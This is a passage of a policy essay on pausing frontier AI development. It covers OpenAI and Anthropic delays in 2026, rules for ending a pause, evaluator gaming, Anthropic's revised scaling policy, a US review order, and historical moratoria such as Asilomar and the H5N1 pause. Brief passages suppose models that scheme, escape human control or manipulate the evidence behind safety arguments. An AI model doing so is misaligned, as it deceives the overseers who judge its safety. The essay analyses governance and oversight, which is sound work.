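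Supporters also argue that, whatever the motives for these delays, they gave the companies practice. A company that has never paused its work may find it hard to do so for the first time under difficult conditions. OpenAI has learned that it can shut down its most capable models within days, do a defined piece of work and start again. Anthropic has moved staff from capability to safety, told new shareholders about a delay and stayed in business. This experience should make a longer pause easier to organize. But the conditions were easy, because nobody asked either company to keep a finished model idle for months while a competitor sold something better.

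### Which delays came at the threshold

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was worried about what customers would do with it. This was an ordinary release decision, even if the model was unusual, and the same concern could have arisen with a model that was useless for AI research.

OpenAI's pauses were mainly responses to accidents. The company would have needed to fix its test environments even if it had been far from automating research. But its August statement mentioned rapid progress in internal research, and the September pause was broad enough to matter at the threshold of transformative AI. Models need tools to do research, for instance to write and run code, so OpenAI had to do without its most capable models as researchers for about a week. No other delay in 2026 is known to have required this.

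Anthropic's pretraining delay comes closest to a safety buffer in its timing and purpose. The company chose it in advance, for safety work, in the same month that METR reported how much AI was speeding up its research. The delay is much narrower than OpenAI's September pause, because Anthropic's existing models can keep doing research during the six weeks. The 14-day waiting period only partly makes up for this, because it also leaves the previous models at work. A full safety buffer at the threshold would need to be for safety work, like Anthropic's delay, at least as broad as OpenAI's pause, and several times as long as either.

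## How a pause ends, and the rubber-stamp objection

OpenAI ended its September pause after repairing its security and trying to break through the repairs. Anthropic plans to end its pretraining delay in January if it is satisfied with its progress by then. Anthropic's waiting period for new models ends after 14 days, whatever happens. A pause's resumption rule is the date, test or decision that ends it, and that rule largely determines whether anything people learn during the pause can affect what happens next.

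### A date, a test or a decision

Whoever sets a fixed end date for a pause makes the only decision about when it ends, before seeing any results. Development resumes on that date even if researchers have settled nothing. If testers found something alarming on day 13 of Anthropic's 14-day wait, the company could hold the model back for longer, but it has not promised to. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

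If a pause ends on a fixed date, a company can use up the time with delays, such as giving testers access late or answering their questions slowly. It can also save up new training methods to use when the pause ends. Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier, and therefore which ones have to wait.

If a pause ends when a model passes a test, the people who write and mark the test decide when it ends. The 2023 idea of a conditional pause relied on test scores. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a version that has since become popular. A company has to present a "safety case", an argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company stops development until it has dealt with their concerns. The company bears the burden of proof, so the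 pause continues if nobody can settle the question. Westover, who opposes relying on safety cases, warns that such a pause could last long enough for an adversary to build powerful AI first. If auditors instead had to prove that the model was dangerous, the company could continue development after an inconclusive test.

A company can game a test by hiring the most lenient auditor it can find. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes Anthropic's proposed remedy for this "evaluator shopping", a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. Companies might also avoid finding out whether their models are dangerous. Westover expects that a rule blocking only dangerous models would discourage companies from running tests, such as hacking tests, in which a model might do something bad.

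A named body, such as a company's board or a government agency, can consider things that no test covers, including how close the nearest rival is. It can also end a pause early, as the US government did with its 2010 moratorium on deepwater oil drilling. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) combines such a body with tests. Developers would have to make a safety case at each checkpoint, and a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse to let them train the next model.

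If the board can't agree, the outcome depends on whether the rule requires a vote to resume or a vote to keep waiting. This is worth settling in advance, because a board is most likely to split when the evidence is unclear. People can also game a board by pressuring its members or limiting what they see. In an appendix to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project imagines failures of this kind, in which the monitoring works but regulators defer too much to the companies, or leaders approve unsafe systems because they are biased toward their own success.

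### If the company resumes whatever it finds

Suppose a company pauses for three months and announces that it will resume on 1 June. It will resume that day whether its testers find nothing or find strong signs that the model is scheming, so their work has no effect on the most important decision. The company can still tell everyone that it paused and let outsiders examine its model. Regulators, customers and its own staff may then worry less than they would have without a pause, although nobody has judged the model safe. Testers who know that their results can't stop the company from resuming also have less reason to look hard.

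In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes a developer's ability to track risk from its ability to hold back when the risk is too high. A pause with a guaranteed end can improve the developer's ability to track risk, but it doesn't hold development back after the end date, even if the risk is still too high.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that testers flag 60% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 are dangerous. The testers flag 120 of these, along with 80 of the 800 safe ones. If the company resumes regardless, all 200 dangerous systems go ahead, and the risk stays at 20%. If it holds back every flagged system, only the 80 dangerous systems that the testers missed go ahead, and the risk falls to 8%. However, the company also delays 80 safe systems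 unnecessarily.

A company could also do something in between:

| What the company does with flagged systems | Chance that a dangerous system goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Resumes on the date without repairs | 20% |
| Resumes on the date after repairing half of the dangerous ones | 14% |
| Repairs none, but tests them up to twice more and resumes with any that pass | 15.7% |
| Holds them all back | 8% |

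The third row assumes that each test is independent, so a dangerous system has a 40% chance of passing each time. If the company can repeat the test as often as it likes, nearly every dangerous system will eventually pass, and the test becomes a rubber stamp too.

Westover thinks tests will turn into rubber stamps even if failing one officially stops development. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgment. They would be under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and might favor some companies. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". In the example, auditors who gave in on half of the flagged systems would bring the risk back up to 14%.

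Westover prefers rules that don't require a verdict on each model, such as a six-month waiting period or a limit on computing power for AI research. Researchers would develop a proper science of risk assessment while the rules are in force. These rules avoid false approval because nobody has to approve anything. But somebody will eventually have to decide when to relax them, and that decision will need the same kind of evidence as a verdict on a model.

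### Why a guaranteed end can still be worth having

Repairs are useful even if the end date never moves. Anthropic used its pretraining delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but the fixes will help even if training starts on time. In the example, repairing half of the flagged dangerous systems brings half the benefit of holding them all back. If the company could repair all of them before the date, a fixed date would be as safe as the stricter rule.

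This works best for security flaws, which engineers can often fix once they find them. It works less well for misalignment, because researchers may remove a warning sign without fixing its cause.

A guaranteed end also makes it easier to get people to agree to a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter". In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let you put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

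Grace may well be right, but investors and rival companies don't have to agree with her, and some of them need to accept the pause. With an end date, they can see how much they are giving up. An end date does less to address the concern in Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume in a worse position, because a rival can catch up during a pause with or without an end date.

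In the example, a pause that ends on a fixed date with half the repairs made cuts the risk by 6 percentage points, and the stricter rule of holding back all flagged systems cuts it by 12. Suppose companies would certainly accept the fixed date, but would not pause at all if they rejected the stricter rule. Then, by this rough estimate, the stricter rule is worth insisting on only if they are more likely than not to accept it.

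A pause can also be renewable, as Anthropic's pretraining delay is, so that its researchers' findings can still affect when training begins. This answers the objection well, provided the company has enough of a lead to extend the pause. A company with a six-month lead that pauses for four months and keeps two in reserve can extend only by using its reserve. It might do better to plan for three months and set aside a fourth in case the tests go badly.

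It is also hard for a company to decide to extend a pause under pressure. Its lead may be shrinking, several attempted repairs may have given unclear results, and everyone at the company may want to clean up one of the doubtful versions and release it. A company that has written down in advance which findings would extend the pause will find it harder to explain those findings away. If extending requires a decision and resuming does not, unclear evidence will favor resuming. Requiring a decision to resume instead would fix this, but would also bring back the fear of a pause that never ends.

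### How Anthropic's commitment to pause changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy divided models into levels of danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The pause would end when Anthropic itself judged that the safeguards were ready.

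People still disagree about whether Anthropic had promised to stop even if other developers did not. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one side points out that early explanations of such commitments mentioned escape clauses and the hope that they would work mainly through government policy. The other side quotes a promise to delay "if needed" and finds it odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". The second side's interpretation seems more natural, since a company that wanted such an important exception could have written it down.

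The tests were difficult to apply even when models were much weaker. Anthropic (2026) reports in the policy's changelog that in the first year it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model to do its best. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But it added that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

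Two weeks later, the company rewrote the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to stop training at a particular threshold unless it could be certain that its AI would be safe. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues in more detail that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and would not commit to following the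 industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

The new policy also replaced the old levels with a requirement to make a "strong argument" for safety. For AI that can automate research, a developer should argue convincingly that thieves, malicious employees and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind these arguments and be able to manipulate the evidence. It thinks the best judges would be third parties with authority over all the leading developers.

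Some commitments to delay remain in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are following the industry-wide recommendations, it aims to follow them too. If it is ahead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a lead.

Under the second commitment, Anthropic can resume once it has a good argument that its model is safe or once its lead runs out, and nobody can know in advance when that will happen. Anthropic judges both the strength of the argument and the size of its lead. If the lead runs out first, it may resume with a model that it has failed to show is safe. A company could also get out of the commitment by deciding that it was never ahead. Public scores would have supported that claim in October 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI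 shared first place on Epoch AI's index. The July version of Anthropic's policy still had an appendix on competitors.

Later revisions changed less. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That month it also gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose members own no shares in the company. The trust can now request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for Anthropic to choose lenient reviewers, but the reviewers cannot stop a training run.

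Anthropic dropped its pledge before any competitor had forced it to. A company that writes its own resumption rule can change the rule as soon as it expects it to be burdensome, and changing a rule is easier than cheating on a test. But nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic voluntarily delayed its pretraining, although the appendix may have influenced that decision. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if safe AI proved impossible, but he does not say what evidence would convince him.

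### The 90-day and 14-day review windows

In May 2026 the White House was drafting an executive order under which companies would let the government examine new models before release. CNN's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* reports that a draft set a 90-day review period and that many companies wanted a shorter one because models develop so fast. Tech Jacks Solutions' *The 90-Day Gap* says the industry preferred 14 days, but traces that figure to a single CNN report that it could not confirm.

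President Trump withdrew the draft on 21 May, according to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands-on AI oversight* (2026). Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that he worried the draft would weaken American companies' lead over China. The order he signed less than two weeks later reduced the review to 30 days.

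Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the final version of the order. Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models it covers. Companies may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, played an influential part in the order.

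Tech Jacks Solutions argues that 14 days would have been enough to notify the government but not to let it run independent tests, whereas a 90-day review would have forced companies to reorganize their release schedules. Length matters, since METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic would not have fit into 30 days. But all three windows end on a fixed date, and none includes the power to block a release. If an official learned on the last day that a model could shut down power stations, they could warn the company and the public, but the company could still release the model the next morning.

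The review could still be useful, because officials could fix weaknesses in government systems before attackers got the model, and help choose who received it first. This argument from repairs is a good one for hacking, but a release delay does little about recursive self-improvement. A voluntary review also slows only the companies that cooperate.

### Outside evaluators and a power to block

The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside the companies would see problems earlier, and a company would find it harder to be selective about what it showed them. They would also already know the company's systems when a pause began, which could save weeks. Suppose that in the earlier example they raised the share of dangerous systems that testers flag from 60% to 80%. If the company held back every flagged system, the risk would fall to 4% instead of 8%. If it resumed regardless and made no repairs,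 the risk would still be 20%.

Amodei compares these evaluators to the examiners who supervise banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The objection is mostly right, although evaluators who can speak publicly may embarrass a company into waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic care about their reputations, but a company with a new model worth billions of dollars might accept some embarrassment.

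A government power to block would supply the missing penalty, and the companies have taken different positions on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in an OpenAI proposal could not block a model's deployment. Eight days after that proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that officials need the power to stop companies from deploying a model, or to deter them, when the risk of a catastrophe is significant. In November, Amodei extended this argument to training and internal use. A pause at the threshold needs that extension because a model at that stage can do a great deal of damage before any customer sees it.

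Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Amodei's proposals as close to a license to train. Under a true license, however, a company would have to wait for government approval. Amodei wants the government to be able to intervene if a model presents an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". If the government does nothing, the company can presumably go ahead once it has met the other requirements. His proposed waiting period has the same default, since it ends on a fixed date unless a named body moves that date.

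Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls, because risk assessment is too immature. He would still rather have the government make those calls than trust the companies to weigh their own risks and benefits. An agency would at least have less money at stake. But if the evidence is as ambiguous as much of what METR saw at Anthropic, an agency that has to justify every block may rarely block anything.

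No US agency had such a power in early December 2026. Parekh points out that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their senators are preparing a broad AI bill. But President Trump would still have to sign the bill, and his June order made even a 30-day review voluntary.

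## Short moratoria in biology, oil drilling and consumer AI

Scientists and governments have several times stopped dangerous work for weeks or months. Biologists halted some genetic experiments in 1974 and some influenza research in 2012. The US government stopped most deepwater oil drilling in 2010, and Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in the country in 2023. Only one of these cases involved AI, and none involved technology that could improve itself. But participants, judges and historians have documented well how each pause began, what people did with the time and how it ended.

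### The Berg letter of July 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into the bacterium *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that bacteria from the laboratory could spread cancer genes among the public. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg saw no real danger at first. But Berg could not promise that the experiment was safe, and he put it off.

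Other researchers made the technique much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an experiment that had joined two pieces of bacterial DNA, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Scientists there asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy asked Berg to do it. By October, John Morrow, also from Berg's laboratory, had copied frog DNA inside *E. coli* with Boyer and Stanley Cohen. This raised the possibility that genes for toxins or cancer could also be put into bacteria. Berg's committee discussed the frog experiment when it met in April 1974.

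The result was a one-page letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter also asked researchers to think carefully before adding animal DNA to bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. Other work in molecular biology could continue as before.

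The letter had eleven signers, among them Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure. They set no end date for the halt, which would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. But they also asked for an international meeting early in 1975, so everyone knew roughly when the next decision was due. They admitted that their concern was about potential risks, since hardly any experimental data existed.

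Nobody had the power to enforce the request or inspect a laboratory. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists everywhere observed the halt anyway. Berg and Singer both helped organize the meeting that followed, so they are not neutral witnesses. Still, only a few groups were ready to do these experiments in 1974, and most of the people in them knew one another. A scientist who ignored the letter would also have had trouble hiding that when publishing the results.

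### What the Asilomar meeting decided

About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference center in California on 24 February 1975, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the meeting ended on 27 February with an agreement to resume most of the work. The halt had lasted 216 days.

The agreement rested on the idea that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of containment. They range from laboratory coats and a ban on eating, drinking or smoking at the bench to airlocks and showers on the way out. The participants also wanted to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which they thought could make the work safer by many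 orders of magnitude.

Some experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that could make something harmful.

Scientists had learned very little about the hazard in the seven months. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Research on the weakened bacteria was still under way. Participants at the meeting therefore settled how to work without knowing whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, with strict rules at first and looser ones as evidence came in.

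### From seven months to four years

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, took another sixteen months to turn the agreement into detailed rules. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that an NIH committee worked through three versions and finished in December 1975. He then insisted on a public hearing, to the dismay of the committee's chairman. By then scientists were growing less willing to keep the voluntary agreements, and several towns were considering their own rules.

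NIH released its guidelines for recombinant DNA research on 23 June 1976, and they took effect the same day for its own laboratories and everyone it funded (NIH, 1976). They were stricter than the Asilomar agreement. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes their two containment scales, one for the laboratory and one for the bacteria. At the middle level of the bacterial scale, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory.

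Within six months the guidelines needed revision. Fredrickson says this was partly because the molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few specialists in infectious disease, who would have known how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. The guidelines also included no procedure for revising them. They stayed almost the same for two and a half years while the science advanced, until a looser version took effect on 2 January 1979.

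Public argument was also fiercest in these years. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on the research at its universities, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA work. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate it, but none became law, because Congress was as divided as everyone else, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

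A voluntary seven-month halt therefore led to almost four years of tight restrictions after the Asilomar meeting. Most of the burden on researchers, in both money and time, came after the halt. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how European governments built a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg that soon became obsolete when the rules relaxed. By 1977 Berg had hardly any time left for research, according to the history of science magazine *Distillations*.

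### Patents, insulin and a broken rule

The halt applied to experiments, and scientists kept competing in other ways. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their basic technique because the legal deadline for filing was about to pass. Yi describes an awkward discussion in Berg's office two weeks before Asilomar about how it would look for Stanford to claim the technique while telling other scientists to go slow. Berg worried that publicity about the patent could derail the safety talks. Cohen later defended the patent as a safety measure, because Stanford could require companies licensing it to obey the NIH guidelines.

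Some Europeans were suspicious even without knowing about the patent. The Swiss molecular biologist Charles Weissmann recalled in 1975 that one colleague thought the Americans were running a "closed shop". The colleague believed the Americans had got the first interesting results and would go on exploring them while a moratorium kept everyone else out. Cassata and de Chadarevian quote Weissmann, who did not endorse this view. The European Molecular Biology Organization responded by helping to pay for the Asilomar meeting and sending its own members. It later pressed for the same rules on both sides of the Atlantic, so that neither would have an advantage.

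The rivalry became much stronger once there was money to make. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and several groups raced to copy the gene for insulin. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA) that NIH had approved but not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February and kept working with the results for another month before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

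The rules covered natural DNA from animals and viruses because it might contain unknown dangers. Genentech legally avoided the rules by having chemists build an artificial insulin gene, which was probably safer as well as faster. Yi thinks a different group might have won the race if Asilomar had not happened.

### Whether Asilomar settled the risks

Berg and Singer count the episode as a success. Scientists have since done millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented hazard to public health. The rules began strict and loosened as scientists learned more, until most such work needed no regulation. Congress never passed a restrictive law.

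However, the good safety record is weak evidence that the halt helped, because the experiments may have been harmless all along. Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Fredrickson argues more convincingly that scientists in 1974 did not know the experiments were harmless, and that uncertainty about a serious risk is a good reason for caution even if the danger later turns out to be imaginary.

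Other critics accept that caution was right but object to who exercised it. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the Asilomar scientists reduced a large public question to the one risk they knew how to handle, the escape of germs from a laboratory. At the opening session, the biologist David Baltimore ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. The organizers decided against inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss the technology's social effects. Farmers, ecologists and most of the world's countries had no part in the meeting, although they later fought over genetically modified crops for decades. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

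The organizers do not really deny this. Berg and Singer write that they left out ethics deliberately, because they had little time and the applications were still speculative. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's admission that scientists feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. Alexander Capron, who attended, said in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that most participants were more excited about doing the work than worried about the dangers.

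So the halt was probably both a sincere response to an unknown risk and a way for scientists to keep control of their field. The wish to keep control may even have helped, since it gave everyone in the field a reason to comply. But an essay that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted for the fiftieth anniversary argues that self-regulation protected scientists' independence for a while and made the public distrust them in the long run. Berg himself wrote in 2004, in a passage quoted by the blog Sandwalk (2007), that the same method would fail with disputes such as those over embryonic stem cells and genetically modified crops. People disagree about those largely because of their values, so better laboratory containment does not help.

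### The 60-day influenza pause that lasted a year

By 2012, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the altered virus could escape, or that someone might use the published method to make a weapon.

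On 20 December 2011 the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the teams' main conclusions and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). On 20 January 2012 the researchers announced a pause in a statement, *Pause on avian flu transmission research*, signed by 39 scientists, including the heads of both teams.

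CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* describes a 60-day halt to research likely to produce H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and to experiments with the live viruses that already spread among ferrets. Other work on the virus could continue. The pause was meant to give governments and organizations time to discuss the benefits and dangers of the research, and the World Health Organization was planning a meeting.

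The sixty-day pause was far too short. The World Health Organization's meeting in February recommended extending it, and the signers did so with no end date while governments reviewed their rules on laboratory safety and security. After almost eight months, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012) that some countries had finished their reviews and others were close. They wanted researchers who had their governments' permission to resume, because they thought the work was essential to pandemic preparation.

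The signers declared the pause over on 23 January 2013, a year and three days after it began. The reason they gave in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* was that some countries had met the aims of the pause and others soon would. Researchers in the United States or with US funding had to wait for the US government to finish its new rules for funding such work, which it did the following month.

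The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it did not keep the knowledge from spreading. The US advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and both teams published their full methods in May and June, while the pause was still in force. From then on, any laboratory could in principle repeat the experiments.

The pause also didn't end the dispute. Most of the people who announced, extended and ended it wanted to do the research, and critics of the experiments had no vote. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. That second pause had no set end date and lasted until December 2017.

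### The deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. On 28 May, with oil still pouring out, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month stop to drilling in water more than 500 feet deep. Crews on 33 exploratory wells had to stop at the first safe point, and the government would not approve new ones. Wells already producing oil could continue.

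This moratorium had the force of law, and Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplies ships to the rigs, challenged it in court along with other companies. On 22 June Martin Feldman, a federal judge in New Orleans, blocked the order. He ruled that the government had not explained why a failure on one rig meant that all the others were dangerous, or why it had drawn the line at 500 feet. Several engineers who had reviewed the safety report behind the order further weakened the government's case by protesting that they had never endorsed a six-month stop.

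An appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium. On 12 July Salazar replaced it with a second order, which was based on the type of equipment a rig used instead of the depth of the water and came with a much longer explanation. The second order was due to run until 30 November, but Salazar lifted it on 12 October, about four and a half months after the first order.

The government had used the time to inspect rigs, hold public meetings and write two sets of rules, which it issued on 30 September. Companies now had to get independent engineers to certify their well designs and their blowout preventers, the huge valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. They also had to show that they could contain a spill in deep water, which took longer. The government did not approve the first new well of the kind it had stopped until 28 February 2011, so in practice the six-month moratorium lasted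 nine months for anyone who needed a new permit.

The drilling moratorium still ended before the investigation did. The presidential commission on the accident published its findings in January 2011, three months after the rules were issued, and blamed management failures across the industry as well as mistakes on the one rig.

The economic damage was smaller than many people had predicted. In September 2010 the government estimated that the moratorium would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, about half its earlier estimate. A few rigs left for Egypt and the Republic of the Congo. The oil stayed in the ground, and the companies could still drill for it the next year.

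### Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training its models on it, and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

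The order applied to one company and one country. It had no end date, but OpenAI had 20 days to reply and faced a possible fine of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. On 11 April the regulator told OpenAI to publish a clear privacy notice, give people a way to object to the use of their data in training, and ask users to confirm their age, all by 30 April. OpenAI could build a proper system of age checks later. It did enough to satisfy the regulator and restored access to ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the service had stopped there.

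These changes were easy to make in four weeks because the regulator had said exactly what it wanted and OpenAI could do the work alone. The harder legal question of whether OpenAI was allowed to train on people's data stayed open. In December 2024 the regulator fined the company €15 million for its earlier conduct. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

The block seems to have done Italian users little harm. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy began to use tools that hide a computer's location, so many of them probably got around the block within days. Under the order, OpenAI could continue its research, including training new models, and did not have to withdraw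 GPT-4 anywhere else.

### The four pauses compared

| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 influenza | Deepwater drilling | ChatGPT in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed it | Eleven scientists, by open letter | 39 scientists, by joint statement | US government | Italian privacy regulator |
| What stopped | Two kinds of experiment | Making or using H5N1 that spreads among mammals | New wells in deep water | Use of ChatGPT in Italy |
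| Who had to comply | A few research groups at first | A few dozen researchers | Operators of 33 wells, and anyone planning another | One company |
| Planned end | None, but a meeting early in 1975 | 60 days | Six months | None, then a list of conditions |
| Actual length | 7 months | 12 months | 4.5 months (9 for new wells) | 4 weeks |
| Work done | Scale of risks and containment | Safety reviews and funding rules | Inspections and new safety rules | Privacy notice, opt-out, age question |
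| What followed | Strict rules until 1979 | Research resumed; second US pause in 2014 | Permanent rules | Service restored; later fine |
| Main cost | Delayed research, mostly after the halt | A year's delay to some studies | Several thousand jobs for a time | A few days of disruption |

Only two of the pauses had an end date, and neither ended on schedule. The influenza pause lasted about six times as long as planned, and the drilling moratorium ended seven weeks early. So the fixed dates did not stop people from responding to later events, which is the usual worry about them. But the people who changed these dates had no competitor who would overtake them if they waited.

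A search for short moratoria finds only ones that ended, so it would be a mistake to conclude from them that pauses generally stay short. The 2014 funding pause began in much the same way as the 2012 influenza pause but lasted more than three years.

In all four cases people mostly used the time to make rules, agreements and repairs, and did very little research on the hazard itself. The Asilomar participants graded the risks without measuring them, and the drilling moratorium ended before the investigators had reported. These pauses are a poor precedent for an AI safety buffer meant mainly for research, unless AI systems can do in three months what took biologists several years. They are a better precedent for the narrower work OpenAI did during its September pause, when the company knew what was broken and could test its fix.

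### Who could stop AI developers

A pause at the threshold of transformative AI would have to cover only a handful of companies. In this respect it would be similar to the influenza pause, and much easier than a pause on oil drilling or on recombinant DNA research, which ordinary university laboratories could soon do with cheap materials. A frontier training run also needs a huge data center, which is much easier to notice than a recombinant DNA experiment.

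But the earlier pauses relied on outside pressure as well as good will. Biologists depended on NIH funding, which the agency could withdraw from anyone who broke its guidelines. Salazar could stop a drilling rig by refusing a permit, and the Italian regulator could threaten a fine. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who would mostly prefer them to continue, and no American agency could order them to stop training in December 2026.

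The main weakness of the recombinant DNA rules was that they did not bind companies that paid for their own research. A federal committee concluded in 1977 that only a new law could bind those companies, and Congress did not pass one. This did little harm because few companies were doing the work and it turned out to be safe. By contrast, almost all frontier AI development takes place in private companies.

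A government that gained the power to stop a training run would probably have to defend its use in court. Feldman blocked the first drilling moratorium because the government could not justify its scope, and any threshold in an AI rule, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, could be challenged on the same grounds. The second drilling order lasted until Salazar lifted it. An agency could write a justification for the scope of its rule before an emergency and avoid a delay like the six weeks between the two drilling orders.

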